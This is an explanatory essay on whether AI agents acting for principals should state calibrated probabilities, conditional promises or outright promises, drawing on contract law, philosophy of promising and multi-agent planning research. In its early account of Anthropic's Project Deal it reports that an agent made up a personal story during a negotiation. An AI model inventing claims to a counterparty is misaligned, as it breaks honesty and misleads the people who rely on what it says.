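# Should AI Agents Make Calibrated Probabilistic Commitments Instead of Unconditional Promises?

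## Promises, forecasts and probabilistic commitments

A commitment is a statement about what one will do, or bring about, that another party may plan on. For example, a builder names a completion date, or a bank tells a farmer that a loan will be available in spring. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have long studied when such statements bind and what the speaker owes if things go wrong. The same questions now arise for AI agents, programs that take actions for someone, because they negotiate, buy and schedule, and in doing so tell others what will happen. An agent is often unsure whether its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, can deliver. It could promise anyway, state a probability that matches how often it delivers, or commit in some more limited way.

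Some companies already let AI agents make commitments on their behalf. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators to close binding deals with suppliers, in volumes no human team could manage. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) describes a November update to Amazon's software marketplace that lets a company give an agent a budget and decide which purchases, if any, still need a person's approval.

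Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives a closer view of what such agents know when they commit. In December 2025 the AI company had its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without once checking back with the owners, who then met and handed over the goods. Each agent worked from an interview of under ten minutes. One bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, and during talks over a day out with an employee's dog, an agent made up a story about having just moved into a new place. (The dog date went ahead.)

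Verkerke's *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts* reprints the American rules on when a human agent's word binds the principal. An agent binds the principal when the agent reasonably believes the principal wants the agent to act that way. An agent can also bind the principal when an outsider reasonably believes the agent has authority because of something the principal said or did, so a company may have to honour an order it had privately forbidden. But Anthropic wrote that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet".

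### The supplier and the buyer

Suppose a manufacturer needs parts by Friday, and its AI agent asks the supplier's AI agent whether they will arrive. The manufacturer can prepare for the parts by clearing a production line and calling in staff, at a cost of 40. That preparation is worth 100 if the parts arrive and nothing if they do not. Alternatively, the manufacturer can use materials it has in stock to run a smaller backup job, which is certain to be worth 30. A recipient's reliance is what it spends, does or gives up because of a commitment. Here, that is the 40 spent on preparation and the forgone backup job.

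If the parts arrive with probability *p*, preparing brings in 100*p* − 40 on average. That beats the backup when 100*p* − 40 > 30, which is to say when *p* is above 0.7. For other numbers the threshold is the cost of preparing plus the value of the backup, divided by what success is worth. (Averages are a fair yardstick for a buyer that makes many such choices. One that could not survive losing 40 would want better odds.)

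Now compare a supplier's agent that always promises delivery with one that honestly states the probability, and assume the buyer believes whatever it hears.

| True chance of delivery | Average result of preparing | Backup | Buyer's average result after a promise | Buyer's average result after an honest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
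| 0.6 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

When the true probability is 0.8, the promise and the probabilistic commitment lead the buyer to the same choice. The promise misleads the buyer into expecting 60 when the average is 40, but the buyer would have prepared anyway. When the probability is 0.6, the promise leads the buyer to choose a plan worth an average of 20 over one worth 30. The buyer can also lose out if it hears no commitment, since playing safe when the probability is 0.8 gives up an average of 10.

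The agreement at 0.8 is partly luck, because the same promise would mislead a buyer whose backup is worth 45 and whose threshold is therefore 0.85. An agent that makes only promises has to guess the buyer's alternatives, while one that gives a probability can let the buyer compare the deal with its backup.

Experienced buyers discount promises, but from a supplier's record they can learn only how reliable it is in general, not how likely it is to deliver in a given week. Suppose a supplier promises delivery every week, but its chance of delivering is 0.9 in half the weeks and 0.6 in the other half. Its record is then 75%, so the buyer sensibly relies on it every time and gets an average payoff of 35. If the supplier gave an honest probability each week, the buyer would prepare for delivery in the good weeks and take the backup in the bad ones, for an average of 40.

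These calculations assume that the chance of delivery is the same whatever the agent says. If a promise makes the supplier try harder and raises that chance from 0.6 to 0.75, preparing becomes worth 35 and the promise has helped. Much of the disagreement is about how often promises have this effect.

### What the supplier's agent could say

"The parts will arrive by Friday" is an unconditional promise because it states no condition or probability. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law that Verkerke excerpts, defines a promise as a display of intention to act, or refrain from acting, that justifies the other party in understanding "that a commitment has been made". Whether a statement is a promise therefore depends on what the recipient may fairly understand, and an agent's private doubts do not release it from one.

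"There is an 80% chance that the parts will arrive by Friday" is a forecast. It states what the speaker expects and does not by itself create a duty to make it happen. Even a firm-sounding statement can be a forecast. In *Hawkins v. McGee*, a 1929 case about an operation on a boy's hand, the surgeon had said the boy would be in hospital for "Three or four days, not over four". The court read this as a prediction, so the surgeon was not contractually liable for the longer stay. The court took his separate guarantee about the hand itself much more seriously.

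We can ask that forecasts be calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a calibrated agent gives deliveries an 80% chance of arriving on time, about 80% of them do. Calibration is a property of a record of forecasts, so one missed Friday delivery does not show that "80%" was wrong. Calibration also does not oblige anyone to do anything. A supplier that accurately forecasts a 30% chance of on-time delivery every week is perfectly calibrated, even if it never repairs its trucks.

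A probabilistic commitment adds the missing duty. The speaker undertakes to act so that a stated result comes about with at least a stated probability. The idea comes from research on multi-agent systems, in which several programs plan around one another. *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (2017) defines such a commitment by three things: a set of acceptable states Φ, a time *T* and a probability *p*. The agent must then follow a policy π, a rule for choosing its actions, under which

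Pr(state at time *T* is in Φ, given π) ≥ *p*.

For the supplier, *T* is Friday evening, *p* is 0.8, and Φ covers every state in which the parts are at the buyer's dock. Suppose that on Wednesday the supplier lends its truck to another customer and the chance of on-time delivery falls to 0.5. It has broken the commitment, even if the parts arrive. If it keeps the truck on the job and a storm closes the road, it has kept the commitment, although the buyer has no parts. If the supplier had only made a forecast, it would have been free to lend out the truck.

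A probabilistic commitment can vary in both its probability and its deadline. *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (2020) calls such a commitment a "probabilistic promise" from a provider to a recipient, and describes a trade-off between timing and likelihood in choosing its terms. The supplier might offer an 80% chance of delivery by Friday or a 95% chance by Monday. Recipients generally gain from an earlier deadline and a higher probability. Providers prefer the opposite because it leaves them freer to pursue their own goals.

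Any such number presupposes a usable probability. *Minimizing Maximum Regret* separates chance within a known model, such as the rate at which trucks break down, from uncertainty about which model is true. It requires the stated probability to hold under every model the agent has not ruled out. This standard is demanding, but the agent at least has a list of candidate models. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can state the possible outcomes, or their probabilities, with confidence. A supplier shipping for the first time through a port in the middle of a political crisis may be in that position, and its "80%" could be little more than a guess.

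The agent might instead say, "If the carrier collects by Wednesday, the parts will arrive by Friday." This is a conditional promise, which binds only if the condition holds. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had language models play a board game in which players could sign contracts of this kind. A player pledged up to 20 of its points to its partner, to be handed over only if the player reached its goal square. Even an honest conditional promise can leave the buyer unable to judge how likely the parts are to arrive by Friday. To compare it with a probability of 0.7, the buyer has to know how often the carrier collects on time, and the supplier is probably better placed to know that.

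"We will do everything we reasonably can to get the parts there by Friday" is a promise of effort, not of a result. The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international contracts whose text appears in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*, distinguish a duty to achieve a specific result from a duty of best efforts, which means the efforts that a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances. Where the contract leaves doubt about which duty the parties meant, the factors that UNILEX lists include the wording, the price, the risk normally involved in reaching the result, and how far the other party can influence performance. As with a conditional promise, the buyer can't tell from a promise to try how likely delivery is, because full effort might mean a 95% chance or a 30% chance.

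### Information and assurance

In conversation, listeners blur these distinctions, mostly by hearing forecasts as commitments. John Wentworth (2024), in *Information vs Assurance*, explains why by analogy with contract law. A seller who "represents" that a house contains no asbestos makes a factual claim and also insures the buyer by agreeing to pay if there is asbestos. Wentworth argues that people often hear everyday claims and predictions in the same way, except that a speaker who turns out to be wrong takes the blame instead of paying money. He calls a statement that carries this informal insurance an assurance, and one that doesn't mere information.

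In his main example, a friend asks when he is going to a party, and he answers that it will probably be around 9 pm. That is information, and few people would hold it against him if he went at ten. If the friend then asks for a lift and he agrees, "around 9 pm" becomes an assurance, though he has said nothing new about the time. The same thing could easily happen to the supplier's agent. It gives a probability of 80%, the buyer's agent replies that it will book the production line for Friday and asks for confirmation, and the supplier's agent confirms.

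Forecasts can be mistaken for promises partly because the wording is ambiguous. A commenter on Wentworth's post points out that "I will do X" can express a plan, a prediction or a promise. Listeners may also need a firm date. In the same comments, an engineering manager describes how sales staff, whose plans depend on a release date, hear almost any estimate as a guarantee. The manager now tells them "next quarter" when the most likely date is next month, which protects the engineers but leaves everyone else worse informed. If a supplier's agent padded its answers in this way, the buyer would turn to its backup even when the true probability of delivery was 0.8.

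Wentworth was once angry with a grant fund because an earlier statement about its budget for him had gone out of date. He later apologised, reasoning that punishing people for honest information that turns out wrong makes them less willing to share it.

Courts have to settle the same ambiguity. In the Supreme Court of Michigan's *State Bank of Standish v. Curry* (1993), two dairy farmers had asked their bank in early 1986 whether to carry on or enter a federal buy-out programme that paid farmers to leave the business. The officers said there was no reason to worry, because the bank would support them. The couple then made no serious bid for the buy-out, and in May the bank refused the spring loan. A jury found a clear and definite promise, and five of the seven justices let that finding stand. They considered ten years of similar loans and the couple's reason for coming in, as well as the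 officers' words. The dissent saw only "vaporous and amorphous pledges" with no amount, interest rate or repayment schedule. Like the buyer, the farmers gave up a backup because of what they took the bank to have said.

An explicit "80%" is harder to mistake for a guarantee than "we will support you". But as another commenter notes, someone who gives an estimate such as "probably around 9 pm" still vouches that it is honest, and will lose credibility if it turns out to be invented.

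### The case for each side

The case for calibrated commitments begins with the buyer at 0.6. An agent that knows its odds and promises anyway claims a certainty it lacks, and the recipient bears the consequences if it fails. A probability lets each recipient decide whether the odds are good enough to rely on. The agent can also update it from week to week as the facts change, and others can check its probabilities against its record over many deliveries. Some philosophers would add that one should not promise what one may well fail to do, though others disagree.

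The case for unconditional promises is that recipients usually want to know that a delivery will arrive, and a promise gives the supplier a reason to make sure it does, by keeping a truck in reserve or paying for a faster one. A promise also makes clear who has failed if the parts don't arrive, which matters when deciding who bears the loss. A supplier that only says "80%" has an excuse for every missed Friday delivery. Commenters on Wentworth's post observe that such a supplier also never gets the chance to show that it keeps its promises.

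Either kind of statement may be cheap talk, which anyone can make freely and nobody enforces. Wyse and colleagues raise this worry about promises from AI agents, because people can start and shut down such agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to lose. An agent in that position could invent a probability or break a promise without consequence.

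## Whether one may promise what one might not do

A supplier's agent might combine a promise with a forecast by writing, "I promise, with 80% probability, to deliver the parts by Friday." The sentence sounds odd, and the philosopher John Searle's conditions for promising in *Speech Acts* (1969) help explain why. On Searle's account, a sincere and successful promise is about the speaker's own future act. The hearer wants the speaker to do it, and it is not obvious to both of them that the speaker would do it anyway. The speaker intends to do it, and so believes it possible, and also intends the words to create an obligation to do it.

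Most of these conditions leave room for doubt. There would be little point in promising a delivery that both sides took for granted, and an 80% chance shows that delivery is possible. People also often intend things they may not manage. Beddor's *Moorean Promises* gives the example of a co-author who sensibly says that they intend to finish some revisions by Friday but don't know whether they will. The supplier fails the intention condition only if "80%" means that it hasn't fully decided to deliver.

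A supplier either owes delivery or does not, so a promise to deliver with 80% probability is ambiguous. The supplier may owe delivery and be warning the buyer that it fails one time in five. It may owe only a delivery chance of at least 80%, which would make the statement a probabilistic commitment. Or it may be making a forecast and using "I promise" only for emphasis, as in "I promise you it's going to rain". If a storm then closes the road, only a supplier that owed delivery has failed to do what it promised, and it may have an excuse. Searle's conditions fit more than one of these readings, so an agent that makes such a promise needs to say which it means.

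### Why promises bind

What a supplier owes also depends on why promises create obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sets out several explanations, and three matter most here.

On normative power accounts, people can create duties for themselves simply by promising. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, held that we have this power because it is valuable to be able to commit ourselves to others and so cooperate with them. David Owens argues that people want a certain authority over one another. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require you to drive me, and I may want that right apart from wanting to know what you will do. Shiffrin, who also defends such a view, rejects the common requirement that the recipient believe the promisor will perform.

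Poor odds therefore do not weaken the obligation. A supplier that fails nine weeks in ten still owes delivery if it promises delivery. A stated probability can, however, change what the buyer has a right to. If the supplier promises to keep the chance of delivery at 80% or more, the buyer gains some authority over the choices that affect that chance, and can object if the supplier proposes to lend out its truck on Wednesday.

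Expectation accounts trace the obligation to what the promisor leads the other person to expect. In T. M. Scanlon's version, roughly, if A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something, knowing that B wants to be assured of it, and both understand this, then A must do it unless B agrees otherwise or A has some special justification. The stated probability matters a great deal on this account. A buyer who hears an honest "80%" expects parts in about four weeks out of five, so missing the fifth because of a storm is consistent with that expectation. But the buyer also expects the supplier to do its part, which the supplier fails to do if it lends out the truck. The resulting duty looks much like the one in a probabilistic commitment.

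On Judith Jarvis Thomson's account, a promise invites the recipient to rely on it, and breaking it wrongs the recipient only if they suffer some loss. Two buyers who hear the same "80%" could therefore have different complaints if the supplier fails to deliver. A buyer with a threshold of 0.7 prepares for delivery and may lose its 40, while one with a threshold of 0.85 turns to its backup and loses nothing. Friedrich and Southwood (2011), in *Promises and Trust*, see a promise as an invitation to trust, which involves some faith in the promisor's character. A supplier that says "80%" because of the weather can still invite that kind of trust, but one that says it because it sometimes changes its mind partly withdraws the invitation.

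If obligations come from expectations, as these accounts hold, then someone who has broken so many promises that nobody expects him to keep the next one seems to have no obligation to keep it. An AI agent with a terrible record would likewise owe less than a dependable one, which seems backwards.

Conventionalist accounts explain promises through a shared social practice. John Rawls compared such practices to games. Just as nobody can hit a home run without the rules of baseball, nobody can promise without the rule that people who say "I promise" must do as they said, barring certain excuses. Someone who uses a fair practice and then ignores its rule takes unfair advantage of everyone who upholds it. There is a well-known practice for "I promise to deliver", but no general one for "I promise, with 80% probability". Some trades have developed their own. A web-hosting company, for example,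 may guarantee 99.9% uptime in a contract that sets out what customers can claim if the service falls short. Elsewhere, the two sides would have to agree on what someone who promises with a stated probability is obliged to do.

Thomas Hobbes held that when an agreement requires one side to trust the other, it binds only if some power can enforce it. On this view, if nobody can hold AI agents to account, their promises to each other would be void, however carefully they stated the odds of keeping them.

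Scanlon argues against conventionalists that a broken promise mainly wrongs the buyer who cleared a production line, not the practice of promising. Liberman (2020) thinks each type of account gets something right about typical promises but leaves some cases unexplained. None of these accounts rules out a commitment that states its chance of failure, but they leave open whether the supplier should promise delivery outright when it may well fail to deliver.

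### "I promise to, but I don't know whether I will"

Beddor argues that one should not promise what one might not do. He begins with the example of a neighbour who promises to walk your dog while you are on holiday, then admits to not knowing whether they will. He calls this a Moorean promise, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who noticed that it is similarly absurd to say "You have a dog, but I don't know whether you have a dog."

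He explains this with a knowledge norm of promising: one ought not to promise to do something unless one knows that one will do it. Many philosophers defend a parallel rule for assertions, that one should assert only what one knows. If the neighbour knows that the walk will happen, the second half of the sentence is false, so asserting it breaks the rule for assertions. If the neighbour doesn't know, the first half breaks the norm of promising.

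Beddor finds the same pattern when people avoid promising by saying they don't know. In February 1973 the Vietnamese negotiator Lê Đức Thọ pressed Henry Kissinger to promise faster mine clearance, and Kissinger answered, "I can't promise what I don't know." And if a soldier promises to be home by Christmas, his wife can reasonably ask how he knows. It would be bizarre for him to reply that he only promised and never said he knew. Beddor also appeals to the purpose of promises, which normally invite people to rely on them. On a view he favours, one should rely on something only if one knows it, and a promisor who lacks that knowledge usually can't pass it on.

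The judgments that these sentences sound odd come from Beddor and a few colleagues, who report the same oddity in Vietnamese, Afrikaans, Serbian, Mandarin and Japanese. These judgments are decent evidence that a promise clashes with an open admission of ignorance, but weaker evidence that keeping quiet about one's doubts makes a promise wrong. Beddor does not present the norm as a moral rule. He thinks a promise made without knowledge is defective but still a promise.

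If the chance of delivery is 80%, the supplier does not know that the parts will arrive, so under this norm it should not promise that they will. It can promise to have the truck loaded by Thursday night, if it knows it will do that. It can also make a probabilistic commitment to keep the chance of delivery at 80% or more, if it knows it will do whatever that takes. There is nothing absurd about adding, "but I don't know whether the parts will arrive." Beddor notes that some philosophers, himself included, allow a degree of confidence to count as knowledge. On that view, the buyer could know that delivery is 80% likely and rely on that figure when comparing delivery with the backup.

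It is harder to say when the supplier's odds would be good enough for an outright promise, because no probability seems high enough by itself. Someone with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of winning a lottery still does not know that they will lose. In Beddor's variant, the winner dies, and a contestant who tells his family "I promise I won't win" is in no position to make that promise. Yet Beddor also thinks people can know that they will attend a graduation next May, and people surely miss graduations more often than one time in ten thousand. One theory he mentions would explain the difference by whether the belief could easily have been false.

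This makes the norm awkward for software that assigns a probability to everything. An agent that has calculated a 0.01% chance of failure closely resembles the ticket holder and might never be entitled to promise, while a person who hasn't done the calculation would feel free to.

Beddor offers two weaker versions for readers who find the norm too strict. The first requires only a reasonable belief that one knows one will keep the promise. The second requires knowing that one will keep it unless excused. If only a storm could stop the supplier, and a storm counts as an excuse, the second version would let it promise Friday delivery even at a probability of 0.8. Beddor thinks this is too lenient, because the promise still sounds wrong once the supplier voices its doubt.

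### Promising against the evidence

Any strict rule of this kind threatens some of the promises people care about most. Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, imagines someone about to marry who knows the divorce rate and has no track record or special reason to expect to do better than other couples. Believing the marriage will last would go against the evidence, but without that belief the wedding promise seems insincere.

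Matching one's confidence to the evidence does not make an uncertain promise sincere. Marušić gives the example of a friend whose train has a 66% chance of arriving on time. Someone who believed exactly that could not sincerely say "she will be on time", and sincere promising surely requires at least as much confidence as sincere asserting. So on his view too, an accurate 66% confidence does not support a promise.

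Marušić disagrees with Beddor about acts that are "up to us", meaning that we can fail only by ceasing to try. Staying faithful is up to a spouse, whereas getting into Yale Law School is not up to the applicant, who may try hard and still be rejected. Marušić argues that when an act is up to us, we should decide whether we will do it based on our reasons for doing it. The failure rate shows how hard it will be and how carefully we need to prepare. If we use that rate to predict our own conduct, we deny that we have a choice, which he likens to what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith. Marušić (2013) concludes in *Promising against the Evidence* that it can be rational to believe we will keep such a promise, and responsible to make it, even when the evidence points to a significant chance of failure.

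In Marshall's interview *evidence agency and bad faith*, Marušić illustrates this with a marathon that allots its starting places by lottery. You have an 80% chance of getting a place. If you get one and circumstances allow, you have an 80% chance of running the race. You don't control the lottery, so your decision to run has to be conditional on getting a place. But running is up to you, so it makes no sense to decide to run on the condition that you run.

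Suppose the supplier faces the same two uncertainties. The road is open in 80% of weeks, and in 80% of those weeks the supplier resists a better-paying customer who wants to borrow the truck. The parts then arrive with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A supplier that follows Marušić predicts whether the road will be open but treats its own conduct as something to decide. It tells the buyer that the road has an 80% chance of being open and promises to deliver if it is. The buyer takes the chance of delivery to be 80% and prepares, which brings it 100 × 0.64 − 40 = 24 on average, when the backup would have brought 30.

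A serious promise may well make the supplier more likely to resist, but the 0.64 already includes that effect, because Marušić's hard cases are ones where failure remains likely even after a sincere promise. He also argues that recipients can take a promisor at their word instead of treating the promise as evidence. This is plausible for a spouse, since trust is a large part of marriage. A buyer choosing between 24 and 30 has little reason to do the same, and Marušić accepts that recipients have to consider how trustworthy a promisor is.

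Brinkerhoff (2021), in *The Promising Puzzle*, takes the stricter view that promising against the evidence is always morally problematic. But she thinks our evidence often supports the belief that we will succeed where we or others have failed before. A supplier that has delivered in 75% of past weeks may know that this week the road is clear, the driver is available and no other customer wants the truck. Its evidence then supports a promise that its overall record would not. The danger is that a promisor will always find a reason why this time is different. An agent with a long record can at least check how often that reasoning has been right.

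### Promising to try

In reply to Marušić, D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, argue that responsible people who see a significant chance of failure usually promise to try. They accept that one may resolve to do something against the odds. Promising is different because it invites another person to make plans around the result. A friend whose car often won't start should promise to try to collect you from the station, so that you know to have another way home. An Olympic luger whose daughter begs her to promise a gold medal can promise to try, and nobody would think her half-hearted. Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in philosophy, should not promise to write a review, however much he wants to write it, until he has his procrastination under control. (They allow exceptions. If a child will jump from a burning building only if you promise to catch her, you should promise.)

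Marušić (2017), in *What's wrong with promising to try?*, argues that a promise to try often "hides a possible choice" behind circumstances the promisor can't control. His standard example is "I promise to try to be faithful to you." Nothing can prevent a person from being faithful, so the only way to fail is to stop trying. A promise to keep trying would therefore amount to a promise to be faithful, and a weaker promise would allow the person to stop. He thinks the same fault is common even where success depends partly on luck, and that promises to try sometimes put an unfair burden on the recipient.

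D'Cruz and Kalef had themselves described a similar case, in which a car salesman takes a small deposit on Friday and promises only to try to hold the car until Monday. Holding a car takes almost no effort, so by saying "try" he suggests an obstacle where there is none, when he means that he will sell if someone offers more. They call this dishonest, but they blame the salesman, not promises to try in general. They also grant that it is hard to know whether someone has tried their hardest, which gives a person who fails an easy excuse.

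The supplier that lends its truck to a better-paying customer is a lot like the salesman. If it says "we'll try to deliver by Friday", the buyer will probably assume that a late delivery would be due to something like a storm or a breakdown.

A calibrated probability can hide the same choice. "There is a 64% chance of delivery" is accurate and correctly sends the buyer to its backup, but the buyer cannot tell from it that part of the risk comes from the supplier's readiness to accept a better offer. A buyer who knew that could pay extra to reserve the truck. Calibration therefore answers D'Cruz and Kalef's worry about misplaced reliance but does not address Marušić's worry. To meet both, the supplier would have to make a sincere promise about what it controls and give a probability only for the rest: "We will keep the truck on your job, and if we do, there is an 80% chance that the parts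 will arrive."

Less than full commitment is sometimes acceptable. D'Cruz and Kalef describe a piano teacher who demands that a pupil promise to practice three hours a day. The pupil may fairly promise only to try, even though the main threat to her practice is her own lack of willpower. She has other things to do and is entitled to decide how much the piano matters. A supplier could likewise sell a cheaper delivery service that puts urgent orders first, as long as the buyer understands this.

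### Doubt about the world and doubt about oneself

Liberman (2019), in *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, argues that whether one may promise what one might not do depends on the source of the doubt. Uncertainty is external when something outside the promisor's control might prevent performance, and internal when the promisor might give in to temptation. In her example, a farmer named MacDonald promises to leave his farm to his daughter. If the government might seize the land for a road, he can still be wholly committed to giving it to her. But if he worries that his friends will jeer at him for trusting a farm to a woman and that he will give it to his son instead, then either he is not committed enough, or he is firmly committed to something he expects to be too weak to do.

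Liberman requires that a promise have a morally acceptable aim, not deceive, be made in good faith, and rest on a realistic view of the promisor's own abilities. Good faith means being committed firmly enough to turn down a more attractive option later. External uncertainty threatens only the requirement not to deceive, and the promisor can meet it by disclosing any risk that isn't already known to both sides. Internal uncertainty undermines either good faith or realism, and disclosure does not fix that. MacDonald has an excuse for not giving his daughter the farm if the government takes the land, but not if he gives way to his friends. Liberman allows some self-doubt, but less when the recipient has more at stake.

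If the supplier's only doubt is about the road, it may promise Friday delivery outright, provided it tells the buyer that the road closes one week in five. But if it doubts whether it will resist the other customer, it should not promise delivery until it has dealt with that temptation, even if it tells the buyer exactly how likely it is to give in.

Liberman's example is Carmen Trutanich, who ran for Los Angeles city attorney in 2008. He pledged not to seek higher office during his term and, if he did, to take out a full-page newspaper advertisement calling himself a liar. He did seek it, but the advertisement never appeared. Liberman suggests that Trutanich could have paid the newspaper in advance and authorised it to print the page if he ran. The supplier could similarly give the buyer control of the truck for the week, which would raise the chance of delivery from 0.64 to 0.8 and make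 preparing worth 40 to the buyer. Accurately stating the 0.64 would have helped the buyer less, because it would only have led to the backup, worth 30.

Beddor answers both Marušić and Liberman. He argues that a useful promise can still break the knowledge norm. He considers a smoker who promises to quit, knowing that most attempts fail. The promise may be worth making, because it gives the smoker an extra reason to succeed. Similarly, if someone offered you a million dollars to assert that it will rain tomorrow, you would have an excellent reason to assert it, but you still wouldn't know it. He adds that "I promise to quit smoking, but I might not" sounds as bad as any other Moorean promise.

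This argument works well against anyone who thinks a promise must be acceptable because it is useful. It is less effective against Marušić, because his own argument covers only acts that are up to the speaker, and the rain is not. He also agrees that one can't consistently promise to be faithful and add that there is a good chance one won't be. But he denies that the evidence should decide whether to give up the promise or the prediction.

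Beddor argues against Liberman using the example of Jesse, whose mother wants to know when he will arrive for the holidays. His flight is due at five, but the airline is often late. Beddor thinks Jesse should not promise to arrive by five, even though the risk is entirely external. Jesse could instead promise to do his best, or promise to take a flight scheduled to land at five while warning that it may be late.

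The two philosophers would have the supplier's agent say similar things. An agent following Liberman would write, "We promise delivery by Friday, but the road closes one week in five." An agent following Beddor would write, "We promise to send the truck on Thursday, and the road is open four weeks in five." The buyer learns the same odds from both. If a storm then closes the road, the agent that followed Liberman has an excuse for not doing what it promised, while the one that followed Beddor has done everything it promised.

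What the supplier promised could affect what it should do after the storm. Riedener and Schwind argue in *The Point of Promises* that a promise turns an existing reason to do something for the recipient's sake into a duty, which they use to explain what a promisor still owes after breaking a promise. If parts that arrive on Saturday would still help the buyer, the reason behind a promise of delivery still holds, and a supplier that promised delivery arguably ought to send them. A supplier that promised only to send a truck on Thursday has no such duty unless it said what it would do if the road closed. A buyer that cares about late delivery may therefore prefer a promise of delivery, with the risk disclosed.

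### An AI agent's doubts about itself

Liberman was writing about people, so applying her distinction to AI agents goes beyond her argument. Suppose the supplier's agent accepts the buyer's order on Monday, and the supplier's records show that its agents drop one such order in five when a more profitable request arrives midweek. The agent can't be sure it will do what it is about to promise. Liberman counts doubts about one's own physical or mental capabilities as internal or external depending on whether those capabilities are within one's control.

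This uncertainty is arguably external. Language models usually produce their output partly at random, and their developers shape their dispositions in training. An agent that accepts an order on Monday may have no way to strengthen its resolve by Wednesday. Wednesday's request may even go to a separate run of the same model that has no memory of the order. D'Cruz and Kalef point out that a factor can be inside a person and still beyond their control. If Frank breaks your favourite teapot and begs you to promise not to be furious, you can fairly promise only to try, because nobody controls their emotions directly. If an agent's lapses are similarly beyond its control, it may promise delivery as long as it discloses that it fails to deliver one order in five.

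On the other reading, the uncertainty is internal. Nothing prevents the agent from keeping the truck on the buyer's job. It compares the two requests and chooses the more profitable one, so it fails only because it stops trying. By saying "We drop one order in five", the agent gives the buyer fair warning, but it also announces that it may break its promise without an excuse. The agent's dispositions came from training, but that does not settle whether it is responsible, since people do not choose most of their weaknesses either. Liberman holds people responsible for giving in to temptation, perhaps because they were able to resist or because it was their own fault that they weren't.

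Choosing between these readings would require deciding whether an AI agent has anything like a will, but the buyer may not need to decide that, because the agent is making the promise for a company that has a good deal of control over what the agent does. The company can use a more dependable model, block changes to the truck's schedule, or require a person to approve them. It is like the friend with the unreliable car in D'Cruz and Kalef's example, who does not choose for the car to break down but knows that it does, and can have it repaired or call a taxi. Failures that the company could easily have prevented are closer to giving in to temptation than to bad weather. Those that remain after reasonable safeguards are external from the company's point of view, and Liberman's argument would let it promise delivery if it disclosed how often they occur.

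## What a probabilistic commitment requires of an agent

A supplier that commits to keeping the chance of delivery at 80% or more still has to work out which actions the commitment rules out. It may later want to change its route, or find that the job will cost twice what it expected. Researchers on multi-agent systems have had to settle such cases precisely because they need rules that a program can follow.

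### Debtors and creditors

In the older approach, which Munindar Singh explains in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, a debtor commits to a creditor to bring about some result if a condition holds. The supplier, for example, may commit to deliver parts to the manufacturer by Friday if the manufacturer pays in advance. Once the manufacturer pays, the supplier owes delivery unconditionally. It discharges the commitment if the parts arrive by Friday and violates it if they don't. An unconditional promise is the special case in which the condition is always true.

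The parties can also change a commitment after making it. The creditor can release the debtor or assign the claim to someone else, and the debtor can delegate the job. An organisation often enforces the commitment, as eBay does when it penalises a seller who fails to ship.

On this view, the debtor's private plans do not matter. Singh's example is an airline that sells 120 tickets for a 100-seat plane. It cannot have the goal of boarding everyone, but it has a commitment to every passenger. Outsiders can see whether a passenger boarded, while the airline's booking strategy is private.

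This gives a clear verdict after the event but less guidance beforehand. Durfee and Satinder Singh (2015), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, discuss the usual rules for when an agent may give up its part of a shared goal. One rule lets the agent stop when it believes success has become impossible. This leaves unclear whether the agent must avoid every action that could make success impossible, even if all its actions carry some such risk. Another rule lets it stop when the goal no longer seems worth pursuing, but an agent that can leave for any slightly better option has hardly committed to anything. Buy-out penalties discourage this, but the recipient cannot tell from them how likely the agent is to pay and leave.

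Other researchers had already attached probabilities to commitments, but only as forecasts of what an agent's current plan would achieve. If the agent changed its plan, the forecast changed too.

### Judging the plan instead of the outcome

Durfee and Singh reverse this relation by requiring the agent to choose a plan that fits the probability it has stated. The agent keeps its commitment if it "adheres to a policy that in expectation meets the commitment", regardless of the outcome. "In expectation" here means with at least the promised probability, and the policy has to cover every situation the agent might reach.

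Their main example has a robot and a human in separate areas. A closed gate blocks the human's direct path, so she must either wait for it to open or take a longer route. The robot can open the gate with a switch that works with probability 0.7 on each try. It has time for one try by step 4 and two by step 5. Both tries fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the robot can commit to opening the gate with probability at most 0.7 by step 4 or 0.91 by step 5, but it can never guarantee an open gate.

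Suppose the robot commits to a 0.91 chance that the gate will be open by step 5, and its first try fails. The best remaining chance is 0.7, but the robot has not broken its commitment as long as it tries again. If the second try also fails, the robot has still kept its commitment, even though the human faces a closed gate. If it had planned all along to leave after one try, it would have broken the commitment, because that policy gives only a 0.7 chance. On the older view, a robot that committed to opening the gate would violate its commitment whenever the gate stayed shut.

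### Choosing what to commit to

An agent can usually choose among several commitments. Durfee and Singh describe an agent that can commit to producing an analysis within two minutes with probability 0.95, or within one minute with probability 0.5. The human operator can get ready to use the result if the agent makes the first commitment, but if it makes the second, she starts doing the analysis herself as a backup and so gains less from the agent's help.

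For agents that cooperate, they suggest choosing the commitment *c* that maximises

*U*(*c*) + *V*(*c*).

Here *U*(*c*) is what the recipient can expect if she plans as well as possible around the commitment, and *V*(*c*) is what the agent can expect from the best policy that keeps it.

The analysis includes no figures, so suppose the slower commitment (0.95 within two minutes) is worth 10 to the operator and the faster one (0.5) is worth 6. If the agent's own value is 4 for the slower commitment and 5 for the faster, the totals are 14 and 11, and the agent should offer the slower one. But the slower tool might tie up a computer that other jobs need. If that lowers the slower commitment's value to the agent from 4 to 1, the totals tie at 11. Any further drop would make 0.5 the better offer, even though the agent could have offered 0.95.

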